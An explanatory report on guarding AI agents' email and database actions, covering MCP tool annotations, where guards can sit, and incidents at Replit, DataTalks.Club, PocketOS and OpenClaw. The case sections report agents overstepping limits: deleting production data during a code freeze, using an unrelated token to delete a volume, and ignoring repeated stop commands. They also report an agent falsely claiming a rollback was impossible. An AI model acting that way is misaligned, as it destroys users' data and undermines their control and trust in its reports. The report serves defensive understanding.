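# Guarding the email and database actions of AI agents

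## How a tool call becomes an email or a database change

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model itself produces only text. Without tools, it suggests steps, and the user opens the calendar, sends the email and updates the customer records (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Connectors let the agent do this work instead. A connector is software that lets an agent act on an outside service, such as a mailbox or a database, using stored credentials (a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of identity).

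Through a tool call, a mistake in the model's text can empty a database table or send a message to the wrong customer, so companies put guards around their agents. A guard is any check or limit outside the agent's reasoning that can stop, hold or narrow an action. What a guard can catch depends on where it sits between the request and its effect, and on how much information it has there.

### One request, step by step

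Suppose an employee of a web shop types "mark order 42 as shipped and tell the customer" to an AI agent. The agent has one connector to the order database and another to the company's mailbox. Before the employee typed anything, the agent program had fetched a list of tools from each connector and placed both lists in the model's input. The lists give each tool's name, a plain-language description of it and the arguments it expects.

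The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool name and arguments:

```json
{ "name": "update_order_status",
  "arguments": { "order_id": 42, "status": "shipped" } }
```

Nothing has happened to the order yet. The agent program receives this text and can refuse it, hold it for approval or pass it on. If the program passes it on, the connector checks the arguments, fetches the stored credential and builds a statement in SQL, the language of most business databases:

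```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 42;
```

The database checks that the account behind the credential may update this table, executes the statement and reports that one row changed. The connector passes this result to the agent program, which adds it to the model's input. The model then generates a second call, to a `send_email` tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The email connector attaches an access token and sends a request to the mail service, which accepts the message, returns an identifier and soon delivers the message to a server that the shop does not control.

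Some connectors offer a more general tool, often with a name like `execute_sql`, for which the model writes the whole SQL statement. The call follows the same path, but it can do anything the database account is allowed to do, rather than only change one field of one order as `update_order_status` does.

Each party along the way works with a different part of the picture:

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
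|---|---|---|
| Employee | The intention, and knowledge of the shop | The exact call and statement, unless the program displays them |
| Model | The request, the tool descriptions, earlier results | The credential, and any fact about the database outside its input |
| Agent program | The conversation, the tool name, the arguments | The finished statement and its effects |
| Connector | The arguments, the credential, the statement | The conversation, and so the reason for the call |
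| Database or mail service | The statement or request, the credential, its own data | The original request, and whether a person agreed to this action |

The database receives a valid credential and a well-formed statement, but neither shows what the employee intended. Its permission check determines only whether this account may update orders. The database has no way to check whether order 42 has left the warehouse or whether the employee meant order 24.

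The report that comes back can also leave out some of what the database did. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A trigger, which is stored code that runs by itself when a table changes, also inserts a notification. The agent's call was well formed, the connector dispatched it and the database returned success, but none of those signals lists everything the database wrote. Reading the invoice back would confirm the requested change but miss the notification. Something similar could easily happen with order 42. If a developer once added a trigger that queues an email to the customer whenever an order ships, the customer will get two emails, one from the trigger and one from the agent.

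A missing response causes a different problem. In another of their examples, the agent program sends a payment request to a remote service and the response gets lost. The payment may or may not have gone through, so a program that tries again may pay twice. An email may be sent twice for the same reason.

### MCP and its tool annotations

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents discover and call tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. In MCP, the connector is a "server" and the part of the agent program that communicates with it is a "client". The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and its announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the same announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company,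 wrote that agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries on Honeycomb's system.

The standard requires some safety measures and only recommends others. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, states that servers "must" validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients "should" show the user the arguments before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and there "should" always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an agent program that never asks for confirmation can still conform.

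MCP also lets a server describe the risk of each tool through annotations. The schema that Model Context Protocol publishes for the July version defines four hints:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the author sets none |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond merely adding data | true |
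| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open range of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool writes data, destroys data, cannot safely repeat a call and reaches the outside world. A client can use the hints to skip a confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before a destructive one or retry an idempotent one after a failure. The protocol's maintainers acknowledged in a March 2026 blog post that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

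These annotations don't enforce anything, because the connector's author writes them and the protocol does not check them against the connector's code. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the maintainers, most clients trust a server once it is installed, so his question remains largely unanswered.

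Even honestly written hints have limits. A hint belongs to a tool and stays the same for every call, so `execute_sql` carries one `destructiveHint` whether the statement counts last week's orders or deletes them. A hint also describes the tool as its author understood it, so the label on `update_order_status` stays the same even if someone later adds a database trigger that changes what the update does. Authors also interpret the terms differently. *Tool Annotations*, the connector documentation from the sales-software company Outreach, applies `destructiveHint` to tools that may "modify or destroy" data, which is broader than the schema's contrast between destructive and additive changes. Outreach also marks all its tools as open-world because they all reach the company's backend. This reading is defensible, but it means the open-world hint doesn't help a client tell one Outreach tool from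 another.

The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is useful even if some servers get it wrong. When safety depends on a server's statement being true, they want the guarantee to come from the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

### Causes of harm, and effects that nobody can undo

The same harmful statement can reach a database for different reasons. The simplest is a wrong guess, as when the model fills in order 42 instead of order 24. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which presents a system that screens agent actions before they run, lists over-eager planning and invented paths or commands among the causes. Anthropic describes a case from its internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository and the agent extended the job to branches on the remote server.

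That case overlaps with a second cause, the ambiguous request. "Clear out the old orders" includes no cutoff date and leaves unclear whether to archive or delete the orders. A third cause is confusion between production, the live system with real data, and staging, a separate copy for tests. The two usually have the same tables under the same names, so a statement that is routine in staging can do serious damage in production. This confusion played a part in the PocketOS deletion, described in the next section.

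Two further causes involve an attacker. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a customer's email or a database row. The agent follows them because models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text that an outsider planted. A malicious connector already holds the credential and can build any statement from the call it receives, so it does not need to trick the agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes between attackers who write malicious content, those who publish tampered plugins, and those who take over services that the agent relies on.

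Yang says accidents are the most common kind of incident, ahead of attacks. The evidence cited is weak because it comes from two benchmarks that ran agents in test environments, which cannot show how often each cause occurs inside companies.

Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. This seems right for a guard that judges the action itself, but it holds less well in other cases. If the connector is malicious, it may do something other than the tool call that was checked, so only limits on the credential or in the service still work. If the user's request was ambiguous, blocking the action prevents the damage, but only the user can clarify what they meant.

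How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether someone can undo it. An effect is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state from what remains after the action, and irreversible if nobody can. A destructive operation is one that removes or overwrites data, or that has an outside effect nobody can take back. Whether an effect is reversible depends on more than the command. A `DELETE` inside an open transaction (a group of database changes that become final together or not at all) is reversible until the commit, when the changes become final. After that, recovery depends on a backup or another surviving copy. The sender can't take back an email that has reached another company's server, and a correction repairs only part of the damage. One call can produce both kinds of effect. The employee can set order 42 back to "pending", but the notice that the trigger queued may already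 be in the customer's inbox.

Reversibility is also separate from idempotence. Deleting order 42 twice leaves the database in the same state as deleting it once, so a tool can be safe to repeat and still destroy data on the first call.

### Where a guard can sit

Along the path from the employee's sentence to the changed row there are seven places for a safeguard.

1. Written instructions tell the model what to avoid, for example "never delete production data". The model itself applies them, so they are not a guard in the strict sense, though companies often rely on them as one.
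2. A program can examine the text of the call or of the finished statement and compare it with listed words, expressions or forms. This is pattern matching.
3. A second model can read the proposed action and judge it. Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, announced such a check for its coding agent. From 14 August 2026 new sessions on several plans use it by default, in place of asking the user to approve each action.
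4. A person can approve or refuse. Under the July version of MCP a server can also interrupt a call and return a question for the user, and the database host Supabase names queries that would delete data as one use. The answer travels back through the agent program, so this safeguard is only as sound as that program.
5. The credential can carry narrow permissions. If the account may read orders and do nothing else, no wording of the call will change one. Giving an identity only the permissions that its task needs is the principle of least privilege.
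6. An outcome check compares the changes that an action makes with the changes that someone approved. In the invoice example, the system that Zhang and colleagues built holds the transaction open, finds the extra notification and rolls both changes back.
7. A backup stops nothing. It turns some irreversible losses into reversible ones, provided that the agent's credential cannot delete the backup as well.

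A guard can check only the information available where it sits. The July version of MCP, for instance, requires remote requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can authorize calls without reading the message body. In the specification's example of an `execute_sql` tool, the header also carries the database region, but the query stays in the body. A gateway that reads only the headers therefore cannot distinguish a query that counts orders from one that deletes them all.

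### Two error rates

A guard's false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of safe actions it flags or stops.

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. It stops 18 of the dangerous calls and 49 of the safe ones. Its false negative rate is 10% (2 of 20), and its false positive rate is 5% (49 of 980). Because dangerous calls are rare, most of the calls it stops (49 of 67) are safe.

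Some developers instead publish a single accuracy figure, from which neither error rate can be calculated. Yang reports 95.0% correct verdicts on 300 scenarios. The guard in the example decides 949 of the 1,000 calls correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. Having no guard would give a higher accuracy, 98%, because the 980 safe calls would all go through, but so would all 20 dangerous ones.

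## Destructive database operations and how agents came to run them

The web shop's database has three tables: `customers`, `orders` and `order_items`, which lists the products in each order. One wrong order status is easy to correct, but other mistakes can delete thousands of rows or the whole database, and the shop must then restore the data from whatever copies it has.

### What each operation removes

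A rollback cannot undo a transaction that has committed, so the shop needs a copy of its data to recover from. A snapshot is a copy of the whole database at one moment, and many hosting companies make one every night. Some also log every later change. A point-in-time restore replays that log on top of a snapshot up to a chosen minute, such as the minute before the mistake.

| Operation | Example | What the shop loses | What normally brings it back |
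|---|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` with a missing or too broad condition | `DELETE FROM orders;` | Every matching row, or all rows if there is no condition | Rollback before the commit, a snapshot or point-in-time restore after it |
| `UPDATE` with a missing or too broad condition | `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped';` | The old values, while the rows stay | The same |
| `TRUNCATE` | `TRUNCATE TABLE orders;` | Every row in the table | Rollback in some database engines, otherwise a restore |
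| `DROP` | `DROP TABLE orders;` | The rows and the table itself, with its triggers and permissions | The same as for `TRUNCATE` |
| Schema change | `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;` | One column in every row | The same as for `TRUNCATE` |
| Deletion of the server, volume or backup | A request to the hosting company | Every table at once, and sometimes the backups | A copy stored elsewhere, or a grace period at the hosting company |

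The difference between routine work and disaster can be a single line. If an employee wants old orders cleared out, an agent might write:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01';
```

Without the second line, the statement is still valid SQL and deletes every order. A condition that is too broad is harder to notice. `WHERE status <> 'shipped'` might be meant to remove abandoned orders, but it also matches paid orders that haven't shipped yet. The database can also delete rows from tables that aren't in the statement. If a developer has linked `order_items` to `orders` with a cascade rule, deleting an order also deletes its items.

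An `UPDATE` without a condition is harder to notice because the table keeps all its rows and the website still works. The error may go unnoticed until the warehouse runs out of orders to pack, and by then customers have placed new orders. Restoring last night's snapshot over the live database would correct the old statuses but erase the new orders, so administrators usually restore the snapshot as a second database and copy the lost values across. This repair gets harder the longer the shop stays open.

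`TRUNCATE` takes no condition. It discards the table's storage instead of removing rows one at a time, which makes it fast even on a very large table. `DROP` also removes the table's definition, so any software that uses the table immediately fails. PostgreSQL, a widely used database engine, can roll back either command within a transaction. MySQL, another common engine, commits both immediately.

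Schema changes alter the structure of the tables. Developers often describe that structure in their code and use a tool that compares the description with the database and generates the SQL to make the database match. If a developer renames `phone` to `phone_number` in the code, the tool may treat the change as a deletion and an addition, and generate SQL that drops the `phone` column with all its data and creates an empty `phone_number` column.

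Prisma, which makes one of these tools, traces most data loss by agents to a handful of schema commands. The worst of these used to be its own `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database so a developer can start over. Older versions of the tool suggested this command whenever the database got into a state they could not manage, and people, and later agents, ran it. Agents also run commands such as `prisma db push` on production databases, though they are meant for development. Prisma's ranking is based on what it sees as a tool maker, which likely includes a lot of schema commands.

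The last row of the table covers the server and storage that the database runs on. A cloud database runs on a rented server and writes to a volume, which is a virtual disk. An agent that deletes the volume sends its request to the hosting company, so the database never checks its own permissions and has no transaction to roll back. Deleting only a backup does no immediate visible harm, but it removes the copy needed to recover from every other mistake in the table.

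### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit runs a platform on which users describe an app in plain language and an agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, began building an app there on 10 July 2025. He was not a programmer and worked entirely through prompts. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) gives a timeline pieced together from his posts on X. By 13 July he was complaining that the agent had overwritten the app's database without asking.

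A few days later Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. During the freeze the agent ran queries that returned no data, and it responded by changing the database. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted everything. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The exact operation is less certain here than in the two later cases. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show the agent naming the command as `npm run db:push`. This runs whatever script the project's developers have stored under the name `db:push`, usually a schema tool of the kind described above. SaaStr's own account mentions only "destructive commands". Oddly, the agent's text describes the database as appearing empty before the command ran, so either the queries were run in the wrong place or something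 had emptied the tables earlier. NDTV (2025) reported that on 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem and confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

The freeze existed only as written instructions, which nothing in the platform enforced. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and heise online describes a project file, `replit.md`, with an instruction to show every proposed change and make none without permission. Development and production also shared a single database, which SaaStr had not realised, so every experiment ran on live data.

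After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack (2025). SaaStr attributes the agent's error to its lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims about the deletion.

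Masad responded by separating development from production databases, improving rollbacks and announcing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit users can now return the development database to an earlier checkpoint and restore the production database to an earlier point in time, going back up to seven days on the Core plan (Replit, *Data recovery*).

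### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught more than 100,000 people. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he knows Terraform, the tool that deleted his database, well enough to teach it, so inexperience does not explain this case.

Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written configuration, and a state file records what it manages. `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, and `terraform apply` makes them. `terraform destroy` deletes all the infrastructure recorded in the state file.

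In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), Grigorev explains that he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another project's website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the website to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

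Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and started to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.

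Grigorev did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems of the course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the command run. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026, it deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

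Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but production was safe from `terraform destroy` until the old state file returned. The command would have been worded the same with either file.

The only limits on the agent were the instruction to delete nothing but duplicates and Grigorev's attention. Terraform normally asks the user to type "yes" before it destroys anything, but this command ran with automatic approval, which skips the question. AWS offers a deletion protection setting that blocks such requests, but Grigorev enabled it only afterwards.

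The nightly snapshots disappeared with the database. The event log still listed one from 2 a.m., but Grigorev could not open it. Around midnight he contacted AWS and paid for a higher level of support, which adds about 10% to his bill. The support staff confirmed that the request was to delete the database and all its snapshots. They then found a snapshot on their side that his console did not show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows.

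Grigorev blames himself for delegating Terraform to an agent and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and he keeps backups outside Terraform's control. A nightly job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup is usable.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account of the incident on X while the data was still missing. Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account a few days later. Crane and Railway agree on the operation but disagree on some of the circumstances.

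According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send this instruction to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service:

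```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume belonged to production, but the instruction doesn't show this because it identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both applied to the agent, but neither could stop a request that carried a valid token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes.

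Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be narrowed and that each one is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single environment within a project, and the agent's token was of the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have kept the agent away from the production volume, but none of the token types can be limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains, which was all that Crane wanted.

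A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway already had software for delayed deletion, which an earlier post by Abdelwahab describes, but had not applied it to this older part of the API.

Published accounts differ on the date and on how much data PocketOS lost. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane refers to "one Friday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also give 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, wrongly describes Sunday as the day after the incident. The confusion over the date probably comes from Crane's post, which appeared on Saturday.

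In that post Crane wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old and that PocketOS had restored it. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) therefore reported that data from the months since was permanently lost. But on Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this to ABC News, as Leib reported. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, a Monday, perhaps because of a time-zone difference. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

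On Saturday, before the data was recovered, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

It is less clear which copy saved the data. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not say which of these his colleagues used. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups.

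Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. His claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" there is too strong, because a fixed set of tools prevents only the operations it omits. If one of the tools deletes something, an agent can still call it on the wrong target.

### What the three cases have in common

Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for an explanation and published the answers. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane called this a confession. A model generates such an answer like any other text, as a plausible continuation of the conversation, which by then includes the deletion and an angry user. The answer is therefore not evidence of why the model chose that action, though some of it may be accurate, and Railway did confirm the call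 that deleted the volume. Replit's agent was just as definite about the rollback, but was wrong. The token's permissions, the state file and the request are better evidence because other people can check them.

Written instructions did not stop the agent in any of the three cases, though some were clearer than others. The clearest were at Replit, where the agent had been told to change nothing. At PocketOS, the rule quoted in the agent's answer prohibits destructive git commands (git is a system for managing versions of code). Deleting a volume is not a git command, but a careful reader would still have understood the rule's purpose. At DataTalks.Club, the instruction to delete only duplicates failed, and so did human review, because Grigorev knew the command was coming and thought it was safe. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that enforcement has to come from the API and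 the token system. The three cases support his first point. They also show that enforcement has to cover every route to the data, including an old API endpoint.

Two of the three operations, `terraform destroy` and `volumeDelete`, were not SQL, so a guard that inspects SQL would not have caught them. A read-only database account would not have stopped them either, because the requests went to the hosting company under a different credential. If Replit's agent did run `npm run db:push`, that command also contained no SQL, although the script behind it presumably sent some to the database. The agent at PocketOS did not use a database connector, so a check inside one would have missed the deletion.

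In all three cases a copy of the data survived. Lemkin could restore his own. Grigorev and Crane both had backups in their accounts, but the request that deleted their data also deleted or hid those backups. They got their data back from copies that only their hosting companies could reach, and neither had known that those copies would be there. Three well-publicised recoveries cannot show how often a hosting company has such a copy. Retrieving one can also be slow. Crane alerted Railway's executives on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but the data came back only on Sunday, half an hour after he got through to Cooper.

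## Email operations: sending, forwarding and deleting for a user

In all three database cases, the data was recovered from a surviving copy. But a wrongly sent email leaves a copy on the recipient's server, where the shop can't delete it. Deleted mail is usually easier to recover than deleted database rows, because most mail services first move it to a trash folder.

### What a mailbox connector can do

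Besides reading mail, the connector for the shop's mailbox may offer tools for these operations:

| Operation | A typical mistake | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Wrong text or wrong address | Yes, until someone sends it |
| Send | A message to the wrong customer | No |
| Reply to all | An internal remark reaches a customer who was copied in | No |
| Forward | Older messages and attachments go along with the latest one | No |
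| Move to trash | The wrong messages, or far too many | Yes, until the mail service empties the trash |
| Delete permanently | The same | Only from a separate backup |
| Change a filter | A rule hides or deletes mail that has yet to arrive | The rule yes, the mail only in part |

The tool call to forward an email contains only a message identifier and an address, and the connector or mail service adds the rest. If the message ends a long exchange, the quoted text may include a discount that two employees discussed a week earlier. A guard that checks only the call can't see any of this text. Similarly, if the connector takes the recipients of a reply-all from the thread, the call doesn't list them.

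A filter is a stored rule that the mail service applies to each new message, much as a database runs a trigger. Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to keep newsletters out of the inbox, and the agent creates a filter that deletes every message containing the word "unsubscribe". Customers who reply to the shop's marketing emails often quote that word, so the filter deletes their questions too. It keeps deleting messages after the agent has finished, without any further tool calls to block.

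### Why delivery is final and the trash is not

To deliver an email, the shop's mail server connects to the recipient's server, gives the addresses, transmits the text and waits for a reply. Once the recipient's server accepts the message, it has its own copy and is responsible for delivering it. The protocol has no command for taking a message back.

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. Microsoft's recall feature can remove a delivered message from mailboxes within the sender's own organization, but not from a customer's mailbox outside it.

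Moving a message to the trash only changes where it is filed, and Gmail keeps it there for 30 days. Undoing a bulk deletion can still be tedious if the trash already held messages the user wanted gone, or if the agent archived some messages and trashed others. A connector can put each message back if it logs the identifier and previous folder of every message it moves.

### How sending goes wrong

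If the shop has two customers called Anna Berg, the model may email the wrong one. The address is valid, so the message arrives without an error. A misspelled address is often less harmful because it may belong to nobody, and the message then bounces.

A correctly addressed email can also leak confidential content. The model writes a reply from everything in its input, which may include a supplier's quote or another customer's complaint that it read earlier.

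An agent can also send a message that the user never authorized. The recipient cannot tell, because the email comes from the user's real account. If the agent promises Anna Berg a full refund, she will reasonably believe the shop promised it.

A vague goal can lead agents to send unwanted email, as happened in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. In December 2025 its agents received the goal of performing random acts of kindness. According to the project's summary, quoted by the open-source software website It's FOSS, they interpreted this as sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Two of the recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. Gizmodo reported that Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, responded furiously in public. The programmer Simon Willison traced Pike's email to the project and found that its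 agents used Gmail's web interface. This matters for the guards described below because a limit inside a connector has no effect when the agent sends mail through a browser.

Some reports of unauthorized email have much weaker support. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes a claim based on unverified screenshots, with no independent evidence that any message was sent. The Sent folder or the mail service's log would be better evidence than the chat.

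Duplicates usually come from retries after a lost response, as in the earlier payment example, but scheduled agents can repeat an action without any error. In *I Accidentally Spammed My Only Customer 12 Times in 90 Minutes*, a post written in the voice of an AI agent that runs a small business, Patrick describes scheduled runs that each detected the same login problem and sent the same customer another explanation. The mechanism is believable, although nobody has verified the story and its numbers don't quite fit. A run every 30 minutes would produce about four emails in 90 minutes rather than twelve.

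The usual remedy is a key that identifies the intended message, such as `order-42-shipped`. The connector records the key and refuses a second message with the same one. The key has to come from the task, because a new random key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new message. A crash between sending the message and recording the key can lead to a second copy if the connector sends first, or to no message at all if it records first. The connector can often find out whether the message was sent by checking the Sent folder. The agent that wrote to Pike had planned a crude version of this check, by confirming that the folder had grown from 58 messages to 59.

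One small mistake in a mass mailing can affect thousands of people. The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* describes an April 2026 case at a Singapore food company, where an employee asked an AI tool for a program to send marketing emails in batches. The program put 1,000 customers on each email with all their addresses visible, exposing more than 95,000 addresses in total. Changing a couple of brackets in the code would have prevented this. The employee checked the program's activity logs but not the test email itself, and so confirmed only that something had been sent. Singapore's data protection regulator called this human error, and no agent was acting on its own, but an agent that writes and runs its own mailing code could make the same mistake.

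### The OpenClaw inbox deletion, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to email and chat services. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. She then ran it on her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting mail without asking.

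Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

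Yue blames compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent program replaces the older parts with a summary, which can omit details. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary omitted her instruction. The test inbox was too small to fill the window, which would explain why weeks of successful tests did not reveal the problem.

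Yue's explanation fits the way compaction works, though only comparing the summary with the original conversation could confirm it. The agent's later answer seems to contradict her. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But she had just repeated the rule in her question, so the reply doesn't show that the rule was still in the model's input during the deletions.

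TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. Yue's post gives no figure, and the agent's reply mentions only "hundreds" that it had "bulk-trashed and archived". If the agent's description is accurate, she could have restored them from Gmail's trash and archive. Neither Hindustan Times nor Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports whether she did.

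After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, which survives compaction. That makes the rule less likely to disappear, but it is still an instruction that the model has to apply. For the new inbox, Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require only read access. According to Tom's Hardware, the same agent was archiving mail in other accounts at the time, so it needed broader access there. A separate, read-only credential for the new inbox would have allowed both jobs and blocked the deletions.

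### What Gmail and Microsoft permissions allow

When a user connects a mailbox, the mail service asks which permissions the connector should have and issues a token that carries them. Google calls these permissions scopes. Microsoft issues its own through Graph, the interface by which other programs reach Outlook mailboxes. The main ones compare as follows:

| Permission | Read | Write drafts | Send | Delete |
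|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gmail `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gmail `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| Gmail `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | To trash only |
| Gmail full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |
| Microsoft `Mail.Read` | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft `Mail.ReadWrite` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft `Mail.Send` | No | No | Yes | No |

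In Gmail, any permission that lets an app write drafts also lets it send email. Google describes the `gmail.compose` scope as "Manage drafts and send emails" and offers no scope for drafts alone. Microsoft separates drafting from sending. According to the reference page *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, this permission for shared mailboxes lets an app create, read, update and delete mail but not send it.

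Gmail's scopes are better at preventing permanent deletion. A connector with `gmail.modify` can move every message to the trash but cannot bypass the trash to delete a message permanently, and Google tells developers to request full access only if they need to do that. However, Google's *Restricted Scopes* specifies that any connector using the older mail protocols IMAP, POP3 or SMTP needs the full-access scope. Creating or editing filters requires another scope, `gmail.settings.basic`, which an agent that answers customers does not need.

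Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` permission currently lets an app change the text of a message that has already arrived, which users may not expect. An agent trying to edit its own draft could overwrite a customer's complaint by mistake, and the original text would not be in the trash because nothing was deleted. Microsoft will remove this ability on 31 December 2026, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). After that, an app will need one of the new Mail-Advanced permissions to change the subject, body or recipients of any message that isn't a draft. An administrator must approve each of these permissions. The basic one, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, doesn't allow an app to send mail.

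Which accounts an agent can send from with `Mail.Send` also depends on its token. If the token belongs to a signed-in employee, the agent sends as that employee. If it belongs to the application and an administrator has consented, the agent can send as any user, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*. Someone setting up an agent for the support mailbox could therefore also let it send email from the chief executive's address.

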